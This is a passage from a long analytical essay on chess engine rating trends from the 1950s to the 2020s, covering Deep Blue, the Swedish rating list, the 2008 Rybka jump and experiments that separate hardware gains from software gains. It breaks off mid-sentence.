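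AI Impacts looked for the sources of both charts and found none. Coles's chart also shows a machine rated over 1000 around 1950, seven years before the first complete chess program existed, so that point can't be a rating earned in games by a complete program. Moravec's 800 is for a year in which a program could play, but it is the usual figure for a human beginner and may only be someone's impression of the program's play.

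Luke Muehlhauser's 2011 compilation is better documented, because he listed the source of each point, and Grace reprints his note. His ratings for MacHack in 1965, Chess 3.0 and Chess 4.6 come from a Computer Museum report, and those from Fritz 6.0 onwards come from the Swedish list. But most of those in between, from Chess 2.5 to Deep Blue, come from the same page of Moravec's book, where the chart has no sources. Muehlhauser's graph is therefore not independent support for Moravec's. He also left out everything before 1965 and, to avoid clutter, removed a few other entries that he said were not outliers.

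Ratings for a single machine can differ widely, as those for the Super Constellation show. An old text on the Dutch collectors' site schaakcomputers.nl gives its official rating as 2018. In *Novag Super Constellation strength* (1993), a newsgroup poster quotes 1807 from a list by Eric Hallsworth and guesses that this corresponds to about 1900 on the American scale. The Swedish list gives 1631. A graph that started at 2018 and continued with the top machines on the Swedish list would rise by 27 points a year up to 1996, less than half as fast as a graph using only Swedish ratings.

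### Why the published slopes differ

| Slope per year | Period | Machines | Where the ratings come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 40 (Coles) | 1960 to about 1993 | leading programs | no source given |
| about 50 (Grace) | 1985 to 2007 | dedicated computers and PCs | Swedish list |
| 37.6 (Thompson and colleagues) | 1957 to 2019 | leading programs | games against people to 2006, then the World Computer Chess Championship |

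Some of the difference comes from the choice of starting year. In 1985 the Mephisto Amsterdam raised the top rating on the Swedish list by 196 points, the largest gain of any year up to 2007. Grace's period begins after that gain. Counting from 1984 instead gives 57 points a year up to 2007, and 54 up to 2020.

The long series depend on their starting values in the same way. Ratings rose by an average of 44 points a year between 1957, starting from 800, and 2019, when the top program on the Swedish list was rated 3529. But AI Impacts found that people commonly rate the programs of the 1950s and 1960s anywhere between 800 and 1200. Starting from 1200 lowers the average to 37.6, so a guess about one program in 1957 can change the 62-year average by more than six points a year. Thompson and colleagues also arrived at 37.6, but they used other data, so the match is a coincidence.

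The choice of machines probably matters more. The Swedish list covers machines a hobbyist could buy. In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson put Belle, which had special circuits, at about 2300, while the best commercial machine on the list was rated 1631. No commercial machine passed 2300 on the Swedish scale until 1995. American ratings ran about 150 points higher than Swedish ones, which explains only part of the gap. Commercial machines started far behind the best computers and gained on them over the next two decades, so a series that follows commercial machines will be steeper than one that follows the strongest program on any hardware.

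The third cause is the opponents. Sonas calculated the ratings at which top programs' expected scores against humans would match their actual scores. These were 2444 for 1995 to 1997, 2647 for 1998 to 2000, and 62 points more for 2001 to 2003. That is a gain of 265 points in six years, or 44 a year. The leader of the Swedish list gained 422 points from 1996 to 2002, or 70 a year. Some of that difference may be chance, because the human opponents changed from one period to the next. Still, it is consistent with Tomic's argument and the correction of 2000. About 40 points a year is a better estimate of progress against people than the Swedish list's 50 or more.

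### Extending the line

A straight line fitted by least squares to the twelve year-end leaders from 1984 to 1996 has the equation

rating = 1739 + 54.1 × (year − 1984)

The leaders do not follow it closely. They start 108 points below the line, are 75 above it in 1990, and are 51 below it again in 1996. Even so, it predicts the later leaders well:

| Year | Line of 1984–1996, extended | Actual leader |
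|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2604 | 2607 |
| 2006 | 2928 | 2902 |
| 2012 | 3253 | 3221 |
| 2020 | 3685 | 3573 |

This is hindsight, and a forecaster in 1996 might easily have chosen a worse line. The leaders had gained 85 points a year from 1984 to 1990 but only 33 a year from 1990 to 1996. A forecaster who took this as a slowdown and extended the recent rate would have predicted 2669 for 2006, more than 230 points too low. The forecaster would also have read every rating about 100 points too high, as the association did, and so expected programs to reach any given human rating two years too early.

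Coles extended his line beyond the present, which his chart marks at about 1993, and AI Impacts judged the later part approximately correct. Forecasts based on search depth, such as the 3400 from Hsu's team, were less accurate. A forecast by calendar year has the advantage that it doesn't require knowing how many rating points each ply or each doubling of speed adds. It assumes only that hardware and programming together will keep raising ratings at the same rate.

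Sonas rejected the same extrapolation in November 2003. The Swedish list implied that programs were gaining about 70 points a year, 40 from hardware and 30 from software, and its top programs had reached 2800. He thought much of this gain showed only against older programs. An engine that sees 17 moves ahead will beat one that sees 15, but the two are much alike to a human who looks nowhere near that far ahead. New programs could also exploit holes in the opening libraries of old ones. In his data, humans rated above 2550 were doing as well against computers as they had five years earlier. He found no compelling evidence that programs would soon pull ahead of the best players.

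Sonas had good reasons to distrust how fast ratings rose on the list, but later ratings contradicted his conclusion. In 2006 Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish list, above Garry Kasparov's record of 2851. A steady rise of 40 points a year instead of 70 would have delayed this by a few years at most.

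## 1997 to 2008: passing the human champion, and whether the line bent

Programs passed the best human players between 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue won a match against Garry Kasparov, and 2006, when Rybka 1.2's rating on the Swedish list passed Kasparov's record. If reaching the champion's level affected how programs improved, the top rating should either jump by several years' worth of points near 2850 or keep rising from there at a different yearly rate.

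### Why a break seemed likely or unlikely

Programmers had learned a lot from strong players. Grandmasters wrote opening books, pointed out the programs' mistakes and advised on what an evaluation function should reward. Once a program beats every grandmaster, this advice is less useful, and its programmer can no longer find its weaknesses by watching it lose to people.

Beating the champion also removed the best reason to spend money on chess hardware. Thompson and colleagues estimated that the cost of the hardware chess programs ran on peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and then fell. They argue that people generally pay for more computing power because tests show that it improves results, but they acknowledge that this may be less true of chess after 1997. With less money at stake, owners may have checked less carefully whether the extra power helped.

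On the other hand, an engine searches the same way against any opponent. Doubling its speed adds about 0.4 ply at any level, and chess is complex enough to allow much stronger play than that of the best humans. Programmers could test a new version in thousands of games against older versions and rival engines, with no human involved. They also didn't need IBM's budget, because sales of ordinary PCs paid for the development of faster processors. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the computing power a chess programmer could buy for a given sum grew by about 51% a year, close to the pace of Moore's Law.

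Programmers had also begun to learn from one another. Robert Houdart, whose engine Houdini topped the ratings in 2013, told an interviewer that twenty years earlier an author had to invent every part of an engine. He could draw on ideas from two open-source engines, Stockfish and Ippolit. Grace, who quotes him, found no general increase in the rate of progress that this sharing could explain. Sharing ideas may still have replaced some of what grandmasters used to contribute.

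If progress depended on money, the line should bend soon after 1997. If it depended on human teachers, the bend should come several years later, when programs on ordinary computers passed the best human players.

### Deep Blue reached the level early

Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, using 480 processors designed only for chess. Thompson and colleagues fitted a trend to the speeds of 43 programs. With 1957 as its starting year, the trend gives roughly a million positions a second for 1997, so Deep Blue was nearly 200 times as fast as the trend for its year. At the average growth of 38% a year, other programs would have needed about 16 years to catch up in speed. The Deep Blue team had expected 200 rating points from every tenfold increase in speed, which would make this lead worth about 450 points.

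Nobody knows precisely how strong Deep Blue was. In May 1997 it beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½, with two wins, three draws and one loss. (Thompson and colleagues date the win to 1996, but Kasparov won that year's match 4–2, and IBM then upgraded the machine heavily.) Under the Elo formula, a 58% score corresponds to a 58-point lead, but over only six games the 95% range runs from about 140 points below Kasparov to about 310 above him. AI Impacts therefore does not take the result as proof that Deep Blue deserved the higher rating. *Chess*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, goes further and argues that Kasparov was the better player but psyched himself out.

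Regan tried to overcome the shortage of games by rating the moves instead of the results. He had the engine Rybka 3 analyse each position, measured how far the moves played fell short of its choices, and converted this into a rating using thousands of games by players of known strength. From 205 moves in the 1997 match, he estimated Deep Blue at 2850, give or take 190 points. He estimated Kasparov at 2585, give or take 260, when Kasparov's official rating was about 2800. This slightly supports the blog's view, although the margin of error is wide enough to include his official rating.

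Moravec's 1998 chart puts Deep Blue lower, between 2700 and 2750. Ratings on the chart rise steadily with search depth up to Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought II, which searched 11 plies and is rated near 2700. Deep Blue searched 13 plies but gained at most 50 points, which puts it well below the line through the earlier machines. Moravec gives no source for his ratings, so this could be a sign of diminishing returns or just a cautious guess.

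If Deep Blue's true rating was between 2700 and 2850, its greater speed put it four to nine years ahead of programs on ordinary computers. At the end of 1997, the leader of the Swedish list was Hiarcs 6.0, rated 2418 on a 200 MHz Pentium. The list's leaders reached 2700 in 2001 and 2850 in 2006.

A graph of the strongest machine of any kind would show a break after 1997, because IBM retired Deep Blue after the match and PC programs needed at least four years to reach its level. The loss of prestige and money did affect the few machines that had depended on large budgets.

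### When ordinary computers passed the champion

AI Impacts dates computers passing the best human players to 2006, because Rybka 1.2's rating of 2902 exceeded both Kasparov's record of 2851 and Carlsen's later 2882. A competing date is 2005, based on Shredder 9. Shredder led the Swedish list at the end of that year with 2808, which was below Kasparov's record but above the rating of every active player, as Kasparov had retired in March.

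Both dates depend on how well the Swedish ratings match human ones. If the Swedish association had not lowered its whole list by 100 points in 2000, Deep Fritz 7 would have passed Kasparov's record in 2002, with a rating of 2859. If the ratings were still 100 points too high in 2006, programs did not pass the record until 2008.

For a while progress seemed to stop just below the champion. ChessBase's *The first chess program to break 2800!* (2003) reported that a program passed 2800 on the Swedish list in July 2003. Two and a half years later the leader was only eight points above 2800, which seemed to support Sonas's doubts about programs overtaking the best players. He had also pointed out in *¿Mejoran los ordenadores más rápido que los GMs?* (2003) that humans were improving too, and he thought that computers were becoming more dominant against everyone except the world's top 200.

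The simpler explanation for the pause is that the association had tested its leading programs on the same Athlon PC since 2001, so faster hardware added nothing to the top rating in those years. In 2006, Rybka 1.2 raised the top rating by 94 points on that PC.

Matches between people and programs suggest a similar date. Regan's table of results includes three drawn matches against the best players in the world: Vladimir Kramnik against Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov against Deep Junior and then Fritz in 2003. In 2005 Hydra, which like Deep Blue used special hardware, beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams by 5½ to ½. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, by then the undisputed world champion, by 4 to 2. In 2009 Pocket Fritz, a program on a smartphone, scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament in South America. Each event was too short to establish a rating, but together the results suggest that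 programs on ordinary computers became as strong as the best players around 2002 or 2003 and were stronger by 2006.

### The slope before and after

The most direct way to test for a bend is to use the year-end ratings of the Swedish list's leaders. The table gives two slopes for each period, in points per year. The endpoint slope is the total gain divided by the number of years. The fitted slope is the slope of a least-squares line through all the year-end ratings in the period except 1994, which is missing.

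| Period | Endpoint slope | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1997 | 60.5 | 53.3 |
| 1997–2019 | 50.5 | 49.0 |
| 1984–2006 | 57.8 | 53.8 |
| 2006–2019 | 48.2 | 38.5 |

Programs on ordinary computers improved almost as fast after 1997 as before, whatever Kasparov's defeat did to budgets. The fitted slopes for the two periods differ by only four points a year. The slope between the endpoints drops too, but much of that drop comes from the unusually low rating of the first leader.

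Dividing the data at 2006 produces something that looks more like a bend. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a fitted slope gives a 95% range of 51 to 57 points a year before 2006 and 28 to 49 after it. These ranges don't overlap, which would normally show that the slope had changed, but they are probably too narrow. The formula assumes that a leader's distance from the line in one year is unrelated to its distance in the next. That is false here, because the same program often leads for several years, and a leader far above the line one year tends to be above it again the next.

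The yearly gains are safer to compare, because an unusually large gain in one year doesn't carry over into the next. They average 58 points up to 2006, with a standard error of about 11, and 48 points from 2006 to 2019, with a standard error of about 23. The difference is a slowdown of 10 points a year, with a 95% range from a speedup of about 40 to a slowdown of about 60. With gains this uneven, thirteen years is too short a period to detect a moderate change in the underlying rate.

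The gains after 2006 are so uneven because the top rating rose by 303 points in 2008, nearly half of the total for the 13 years. The other 12 years averaged 27 points each. The fitted slope is much lower than the endpoint slope because the jump came near the start of the period, so it raised almost all the ratings that followed and flattened the line through them. The rise up to 2019 is 26 points a year when counted from 2008 and 44 when counted from 2012.

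Another way to look for a bend is to extend the line fitted to 1984–2006, which predicts a rating of 3625 for 2019. The leader that year, Stockfish 10, had 3529. After 13 years above the human record, the best engine was 96 points below the old trend, or less than two years behind it. That may be a slight slowdown, but it is far from the stall that Sonas expected.

### Measuring jumps in years

AI Impacts looked for jumps instead of bends, as part of a study of sudden progress in many technologies. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the size of a discontinuity, a jump above the earlier trend, by the number of years of normal progress it equals:

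discontinuity = (gain since the last point / earlier yearly rate) − years since the last point

The researchers first decide whether the earlier trend was linear or exponential, and they chose linear for chess ratings. They then calculate its rate from the first and last points, without fitting a line. At the end of 2007, the leader of the Swedish list had 2935 points, 1304 more than the leader of 1984, which is a gain of 56.7 points a year over 23 years. At that rate, the 303 points gained in 2008 would have taken 5.3 years. Subtracting the one year that passed gives a discontinuity of 4.3 years.

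AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports this four-year discontinuity in 2008 and no discontinuity of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. By the same formula, the next largest came in 1999, when the top rating rose 134 points, or 1.3 years' more progress than expected. Rybka's arrival in 2006, when the top rating on the list passed Kasparov's record, was a discontinuity of only 0.7 years.

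Ten years is a high threshold. To meet it in 2008, the leader would have had to gain more than 620 points in one year and reach about 3560, which is higher than any engine on the Swedish list at the end of 2019. The absence of such a leap is good evidence against a sudden, very large gain in strength at the human level, but it does not rule out smaller, still sizeable jumps. The test also does not detect slowdowns, so it would have found no discontinuity even if ratings had stopped rising in 2006.

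### Taking the 2008 jump apart

The 303 points separate the end-of-2007 leader, Rybka 2.3.1 on the old Athlon, from the end-of-2008 leader, Deep Rybka 3 on a new PC. The association changed its test machine in the same year that a much better program came out. The new machine had four cores instead of one and twice the clock speed, and could run 64-bit programs instead of 32-bit ones.

Grace estimated how much of the jump came from hardware by looking at other programs. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points around that time, which she attributed to the hardware, leaving about 180 for Rybka itself. The new program's effect also shows up on two other engine lists, the volunteer-run CCRL and CEGT. Neither list changed its hardware at that point, yet the top rating on each jumped when Rybka 3 appeared.

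The association had also tested the new program on the old machine, which allows a more direct comparison. According to ChessBase's *Rybka Fritz lead on the computer rating lists*, the September 2008 list rated Deep Rybka 3 at 3066 on the Athlon and 3238 on the new PC. The new program therefore added 131 points on unchanged hardware, and the new hardware added another 172. Deep Fritz 11 gained a similar 166 points from the new hardware.

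| Evidence | Better program | Faster machine |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain of all programs (Grace) | about 180 | 120 |
| Deep Rybka 3 on both machines (ChessBase) | 131 | 172 |

The forum post *CEGT* (Schüle, 2008), by one of that list's testers, gives a third, lower figure for the program, putting Rybka 3 about 80 points above the previous version at slow time controls. This figure and the Swedish list's can both be right, because the testing conditions were different and the earlier version may not have been the one that led the Swedish list.

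The two leading engines probably gained so much more from the new machine than the average program because they could use several cores at once, which is what "Deep" in an engine's name means. Many programs on the list were probably older ones that ran on a single core and could not use three quarters of the new processor. Their presence would also explain a puzzle in Grace's account of the 120 points. She estimated, from different versions of Rybka, that each doubling of the number of cores adds 30 to 60 points and that 64-bit software adds about 30. Two doublings of the cores and the change to 64-bit software would then account for at least about 90 of the 120 points, leaving at most about 30 for the doubled clock speed, well below the association's own rule of about 70 points per doubling.

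The estimate is closer to the actual gain for engines that could use the whole machine. Grace also quotes two rules of thumb from chess forums, 60 points for doubling a processor's speed and 40 for doubling the number of processors. One doubling of speed (60), two doublings of cores (80) and the 64-bit software (30) add up to 170 points, almost exactly what Deep Rybka 3 and Deep Fritz 11 gained. The match is partly luck, because the rules are rough.

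The hardware share of the jump came from seven years of processor improvements entering the list at once when the association replaced its Athlon, rather than from a sudden advance in computing. Without the new machine, the 131 points from the better program would have made a discontinuity of 1.3 years, the same as in 1999.

Spreading the other 172 points evenly over the seven years adds about 25 points to each year's gain. The pause from 2003 to 2005 then becomes a slower rise of at least 33 points a year. The leader would have had about 2874 points at the end of 2004 instead of 2800, and would have passed Kasparov's record two years earlier. This assumes that programs from 2004 would have gained as much from a modern PC as Deep Rybka 3 did. Few of them could use four cores, so the true shift was probably smaller.

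The top rating was roughly flat for the four years after the jump. The leader had 3238 points at the end of 2008 and 3221 at the end of 2012, and Grace remarks that the top rating fell as often as it rose. The best available strength cannot fall, since the old programs still exist, but the estimate of it changed as programs played more games and met new opponents. By December 2019, SSDF (2019) rated Deep Rybka 3 on the same machine at 3194, 44 points below its rating in September 2008. The jump was therefore probably somewhat smaller than it first appeared, and the progress of the next few years somewhat greater.

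The choice of engines may also have contributed. Houdini was the strongest engine when Grace wrote in 2013, but no version of it appears among the leading engines in the Swedish list of December 2019. If the testers left it out, the list could not record its progress. But Grace found no clear progress after 2008 on the other lists either, so the choice of engines is not the whole explanation.

The top program's rating rose by more than 300 points after passing Kasparov's record, levelled off about 370 points above it, and then climbed again at 44 points a year. If the champion's level had caused these flat years, they should have begun when programs reached it. A slow spell after an exceptional program and a long-delayed change of hardware explains this pattern better than a barrier at 2850.

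### A change of sources at the crossing

All these comparisons are weakened by the fact that people stopped being useful opponents for measuring programs around the time that programs passed the best players. Thompson and colleagues' series switches from games against people to games between programs in 2006, the year the Swedish list passed Kasparov's record. A mismatch of 100 points between the two halves would look like a sudden jump worth nearly three years of progress, or could hide a real jump of that size.

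Their data are also too scattered to show a modest break. When they compared the ratings of 31 programs with the computing power each used, the programs were typically 180 points above or below the fitted line, so a jump as large as Rybka's in 2006 would not stand out.

An advantage of the Swedish list is that it relied on games between programs both before and after they passed the human champion. But a steady rise on it shows only that new engines kept beating old ones. In 2003 Sonas checked the list against tournaments with human players in *Computers vs computers and humans*. After 2006 that check became nearly impossible, because top players seldom played serious matches against engines. If engines had then improved mainly at beating one another, the Swedish line would have stayed straight even as progress against people slowed.

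Regan's ratings, which are based on the quality of moves, could in principle close the gap, since they apply the same measure to people and programs and need no games between them. His estimates rise from 2850 for Deep Blue in 1997 to 3055 for Deep Fritz in 2002 and 3160 for Hydra in 2005. After that they level off, with 3065 for Junior in 2011 and 2970 for Jonny, the winner of the computer championship, in 2015. This apparent bend just above the human champion may not be real, because each estimate has a margin of more than 100 points and Regan warns that the method probably stops distinguishing between players before it reaches 3100. The method measures how closely a player agrees with Rybka 3, so an engine that finds a better move than Rybka's loses credit for it.

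## 2013 to 2022: separating faster hardware from better programs

The Swedish testers ran Deep Rybka 3 on both their old and their new PC, so the 2008 jump can be split into 131 points for the program and 172 for the hardware. Few such tests cover longer periods. Between 2013 and 2022, several researchers tried to make the same split for years or decades of progress, and their estimates of hardware's share range from 30% to 88%. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things.

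### Subtracting hardware from the total

In 2013, Grace studied progress in six areas, including chess, Go, factoring large numbers and simulating physics. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so algorithms accounted for between a third and a half of all progress. For chess, she attributed about half of the progress to hardware, but called the estimates "very noisy".

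Grace estimated the gain from better programs by subtracting the expected hardware gain from the total. The result depends heavily on how many points each doubling of speed is assumed to add. Suppose that ratings rise by 50 points a year and speed doubles every two years. Under the forum rule of 60 points per doubling, hardware would account for 30 points a year, or 60% of the total. With Newborn's figure of 100 points, it would account for the whole gain. Grace's own reading of the 2008 hardware change was that doubling the clock speed added at most 30 points, so hardware would account for no more than 15 points a year, or 30%.

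Grace also had some direct evidence that programs improved. On the CCRL list, which adjusts thinking time to one fixed processor, Rybka 4.1 was rated about 200 points above Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006. The best engine of 2013 using the same number of processors, a version of Komodo, was 256 points above Rybka 1.1, a gain of about 37 points a year from programming alone. However, nearly all of that gain came in the 2008 jump, so Grace did not want to project the rate onto other decades. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats her range of 50 to 100% "with low confidence" and adds no newer data.

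### Christiano's two matches

Subtraction assumes that a better program adds the same number of points on any computer. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted this in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). He divided progress into bigger computers, better software, and software better adapted to bigger computers, and he offered up to $10,000 for an experiment to measure the third.

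His design needs an old engine and a new one, each among the best of its time, and two matches. In one match the old engine runs on a computer of its own period, and the experimenter finds how little computing power the new engine needs to beat it. In the other match the new engine runs on a modern computer, and the experimenter finds how much computing power the old engine needs to compete. If R_old(C) and R_new(C) are the ratings of the two engines with computing power C, the matches measure

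saving on old hardware = C_old / C₁, where R_new(C₁) = R_old(C_old)

saving on new hardware = C₂ / C_new, where R_old(C₂) = R_new(C_new)

If the new engine did the same work as the old one but k times faster, both savings would equal k. They differ because programmers write for the computers they have. Almost no engine before about 1996 used several processor cores efficiently, so an engine from 1995 would leave most of a modern PC idle. It would need enormously more computing power to match a modern engine on that PC, even if the modern engine's advantage on a 1995 computer were modest. Christiano gave the example of a new engine that needs only 1% of the old hardware to match the old engine, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware to match the new one. The saving is then 100-fold measured on the old hardware and 10,000-fold measured on the new.

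The match on old hardware measures how much better programs became at playing on the machines the old programmers had. It understates what programmers could have achieved, because hardly anyone still tries to improve programs for slow machines. The match on new hardware also includes the gain from adapting programs to faster machines. Most published estimates of software progress fall between the two results, depending on which computer the testers used.

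Christiano also wanted to match the old machine's memory and to leave out opening books and endgame tables that programmers had built with large computers. Otherwise the comparison would count some of the hardware's contribution as better software. He suggested checking the results against a third engine, in case a head-to-head match gave a misleading gap.

### Modern engines on old hardware

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) had already run an experiment close to the first match. He ran 10,000 games among Stockfish 8, slower versions of it and several older engines. Stockfish 8 was a leading engine from 2016 that did not use a neural network. He imitated slower computers by limiting how many nodes the engine could search, then used old benchmarks to match each limit to a processor and a year.

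Stockfish 8 played at Kasparov's level of 2850 when slowed to 68 million instructions per second. A 486-DX4 at 100 MHz, a desktop processor introduced in 1994, runs about 70 million. With a program from 2016, a home computer could therefore have played at the champion's level three years before Deep Blue beat him. MChess Pro 5.0, which led the Swedish list at the end of 1995, was rated 2306 on a newer Pentium. The two ratings come from different pools, but a difference in scale alone cannot explain a gap of more than 500 points.

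Hippke put the error in his computing estimates at about 20%, and certainly under 50%. His matching of speeds to years proved less reliable. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) repeated the work using measured speeds of Stockfish on real PCs instead of general processor ratings. The estimated year when a modern engine could have matched Kasparov on a PC of the time moved from 1994 to 1997. Ordinary engines on ordinary PCs reached his level around 2006, so the estimated lead from better programming shrank from about 15 years to about 10.

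The new date is also uncertain. On the revised curve, Stockfish 8 needs about 83,000 nodes a move to reach 2850. In Hippke's benchmarks, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 searches 6,200 nodes per second, so it would need about 13 seconds a move. The curve assumes 22.5 seconds, so a 1995 PC should have been sufficient. Hippke warned that before 2000 the match between speed and year could be wrong by a factor of a few. Real machines of the time also had far less memory than his tests allowed. On the other hand, nobody had tuned Stockfish 8 for such hardware, and doing so might have gained another factor of a few.

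Christiano used further results from Hippke to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the 1995 World Computer Chess Championship. He chose Stockfish 8 because later versions use a neural network. With about 20 more years of progress in programming, a team could have won that championship with a fiftieth of the computing power Fritz used. A team running the old program on modern hardware could have won for far less than a thousandth of what the winner spent on computing.

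A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings and a factor of 1,000 is 10, so better programs account for at most 36% of the combined saving at the 1995 level of play. Christiano concluded that software had mattered several times less than hardware by this measure. But he added that the answer reverses for the 2015 level of play, because the old algorithms basically cannot reach it at any realistic speed. Neither he nor Hippke had published a full account of the Fritz comparison when Christiano gave these figures, so the figures are harder to check than the Stockfish 8 curve.

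### Old engines on modern hardware

Hippke also ran the opposite test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). He used Rebel 6.0, a strong engine of the 1990s. Fritz was the obvious choice, but its versions before 2001 could not communicate with modern testing software. Stockfish won all 1,000 games of an overnight match against Rebel, so the result did not measure the size of the gap between them. Hippke lacked the computing time to continue until Rebel won or drew a game.

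He settled for engines that were closer together in time: Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. He also compared a good desktop processor from each year. The 2013 processor searched 10 million nodes per second and the 2021 processor 78 million, so hardware had become about 8 times as fast. He then increased Stockfish 3's thinking time until it played as well as Stockfish 13. It needed 32 times as much time, with a range of 30 to 35.

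A factor of 8 is three doublings and a factor of 32 is five. Stockfish 13 on the new processor was therefore about as strong as Stockfish 3 would have been on a computer 8 × 32 = 256 times as fast as the 2013 processor:

2³ × 2⁵ = 2⁸

Faster hardware supplied three of the eight doublings, or 38%, and better programming supplied five. Christiano's comparison at the 1995 level found only 5.6 doublings from programming over 20 years, and Stockfish gained almost as many in eight. Because the periods differ, some of this contrast may reflect faster work by Stockfish's programmers. But it is also consistent with Christiano's argument that raising an old engine to a new standard takes more computing power than a new engine saves at an old standard.

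Hippke also expressed the result in rating points. Eight times the computing power closed 189 points of the gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13. The full gap was 631 points in the Stockfish project's own tests, which play each new version against older ones, but only 379 on the CCRL list, where both versions played many different engines. Hippke divided 189 by each figure and concluded that computing power explains 30 to 50% of progress and algorithms explain 50 to 70%.

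The difference between 631 and 379 is self-play inflation, the effect Berliner suspected in Belle's matches, which here makes the rating gap 1.66 times as large. The factor of 32 avoids most of this problem because Hippke found it by making the two versions score equally, so there was no lopsided score to convert into points.

There is a mistake in the share of 30 to 50%, however. Both gaps compare the versions on equal hardware, so they consist entirely of better programming. The 189 points from hardware come on top of them and are not a part of them. The shares of the whole gain are lower:

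| Unit | From hardware | From better programs | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of computing power | 3 | 5 | 38% |
| Points, with the CCRL gap | 189 | 379 | 33% |
| Points, with Stockfish's own gap | 189 | 631 | 23% |

The CCRL gap fits the experiment better. Five doublings were enough to close the gap. If three doublings are worth 189 points, five are worth about 315, which is much closer to 379 than to 631. Hardware therefore probably contributed a little over a third of the progress from 2013 to 2021.

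An independent test supports the 189-point figure. In the forum thread *SMP SF Formula*, Jouni Uski quotes a result from the Stockfish project's wiki. Before the engine adopted a neural network, a version running eight threads played 1,000 games against the same version running one. It won 476, drew 521 and lost 3, a lead of 179 points, give or take 14. Eight threads are worth somewhat less than an eightfold increase in speed because they duplicate some of one another's work, so a lead slightly below 189 points is to be expected.

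Converting points into speed shows how much self-play inflation matters. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to measure research productivity, uses a rule from the Stockfish project:

speed factor = e^(rating gap / 143)

By this rule, a doubling of speed is worth 99 points, so a gap of 379 points corresponds to a 14-fold speed-up and one of 631 points to an 83-fold speed-up. Hippke's measured factor of 32 lies between them. A researcher who used only the rule, with a gap from the wrong set of games, could get an answer six times too large or too small.

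His experiment has two other limits. He played only very fast games, of 30 seconds or less, and assumed that longer games would give the same result. Also, Stockfish 13, unlike Stockfish 3, evaluates positions with a neural network. The computing power used to train that network counts here as better programming, although Christiano had wanted to keep such contributions separate.

The experiment nevertheless gave a better estimate than Hippke's forecast. In the discussion of Christiano's design, Hippke had expected algorithms to account for about 70% of progress over 25 years. He compared the 700 points that Stockfish had gained on constant hardware in about eight years with 375 points from a 400-fold growth in computing power. But at the 70 points per doubling he assumed, a 400-fold growth would have added about 605 points, making the split nearly even. Another participant warned him that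 the 700 points came from Stockfish playing itself. The measured growth in computing power over eight years was 8-fold.

### Why one engine cannot produce a straight line

The simplest explanation for the linear rise in ratings is faster hardware alone. Prost (2012), in *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society*, called the rise a corollary of Moore's law, given Ken Thompson's finding with Belle that each extra ply of search added roughly 200 rating points. This explanation holds only if each extra ply, or each doubling of computer speed, keeps adding the same number of points as computers get faster.

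In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos tested this with Houdini 3, one of the strongest engines of its time. The engine played itself, with one side searching twice as many nodes per move as the other. The first six matches had about 5,000 games each, the next three about 2,000 and the last three about 1,000. Hippke's revised curve gives similar figures for Stockfish 8, at node counts about 7% higher than those in the table.

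| Slower side's nodes per move | Gain from doubling, Houdini 3 | Games drawn, Houdini 3 | Gain from doubling, Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 303 | 16% | |
| 4,000 | 280 | 18% | 335 |
| 8,000 | 237 | 23% | 201 |
| 16,000 | 208 | 27% | 277 |
| 32,000 | 179 | 33% | 86 |
| 64,000 | 156 | 38% | 175 |
| 128,000 | 136 | 43% | 53 |
| 256,000 | 134 | 47% | 67 |
| 512,000 | 115 | 51% | 108 |
| 1 million | 93 | 57% | 35 |
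| 2 million | 79 | 61% | 28 |
| 4 million | 78 | 64% | 20 |
| 9 million | | | 14 |

Houdini's gain falls from 303 points at 2,000 nodes a move to 79 at 2 million. The overall fall is clear, but the margin of error in the 1,000-game matches is about 13 points, so there may be a further decline between the last two figures that is too small to measure. As in Heinz's experiment with Fritz, the weaker side won about as often throughout. It took between 7% and 10% of the games, while draws replaced most of the stronger side's wins.

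The Stockfish 8 column is far more uneven. Hippke played only about 100 games per match at the high speeds and 1,000 at the low ones, so no single number at the bottom of that column is very reliable. But the last four average 24 points, well below the usual rule of 70 points per doubling. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* reports a separate test of more than 110,000 games, in which the gain per doubling also kept shrinking until the curve was almost flat.

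It is unclear why Stockfish 8's curve flattens earlier than Houdini 3's. Christiano wondered whether its programmers had made it better at low node counts, leaving less to gain from more speed. Hippke replied that developers test most changes in very short games, because they can't play thousands of long ones after each change. Such testing would favour strength at a few million nodes a move. He doubted that anyone optimised for lower counts.

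Laskos summarised his results in a rule of thumb, where N is the number of nodes per move and ln is the natural logarithm:

gain from doubling ≈ 18,100 / (ln N)²

This formula gives 78 points per doubling at 4 million nodes, as in the table, and 42 at a billion. With a different formula fitted to the same matches, he estimated 70 points for games with 40 moves in 4 minutes, 55 for 40 moves in 40 minutes and 45 for 40 moves in two hours. All these figures come from self-play. If self-play inflates them as much as it inflated the gap between Stockfish versions, a doubling at 4 million nodes would be worth only about 47 points against a varied field. This is only a rough guide, because the inflation may differ when both sides run the same version at different speeds. The inflation would also have to vary greatly with speed to explain the whole decline in points per doubling.

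A fixed engine therefore could not have produced the historical line. If Houdini 3 had run on computers whose speed doubled every 2.15 years, the average pace in the data of Thompson and colleagues, its rating would have risen more slowly each year. Starting from 2,000 nodes a move, it would have gained 141 points a year at first and only 36 a year about 24 years later, when it reached 4 million nodes a move.

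The record stayed fairly straight because programmers kept replacing the engine. A new engine has a curve of its own, usually above the old one, and the difference is often greatest at high speeds. The yearly rise in the top rating is then the sum of two parts:

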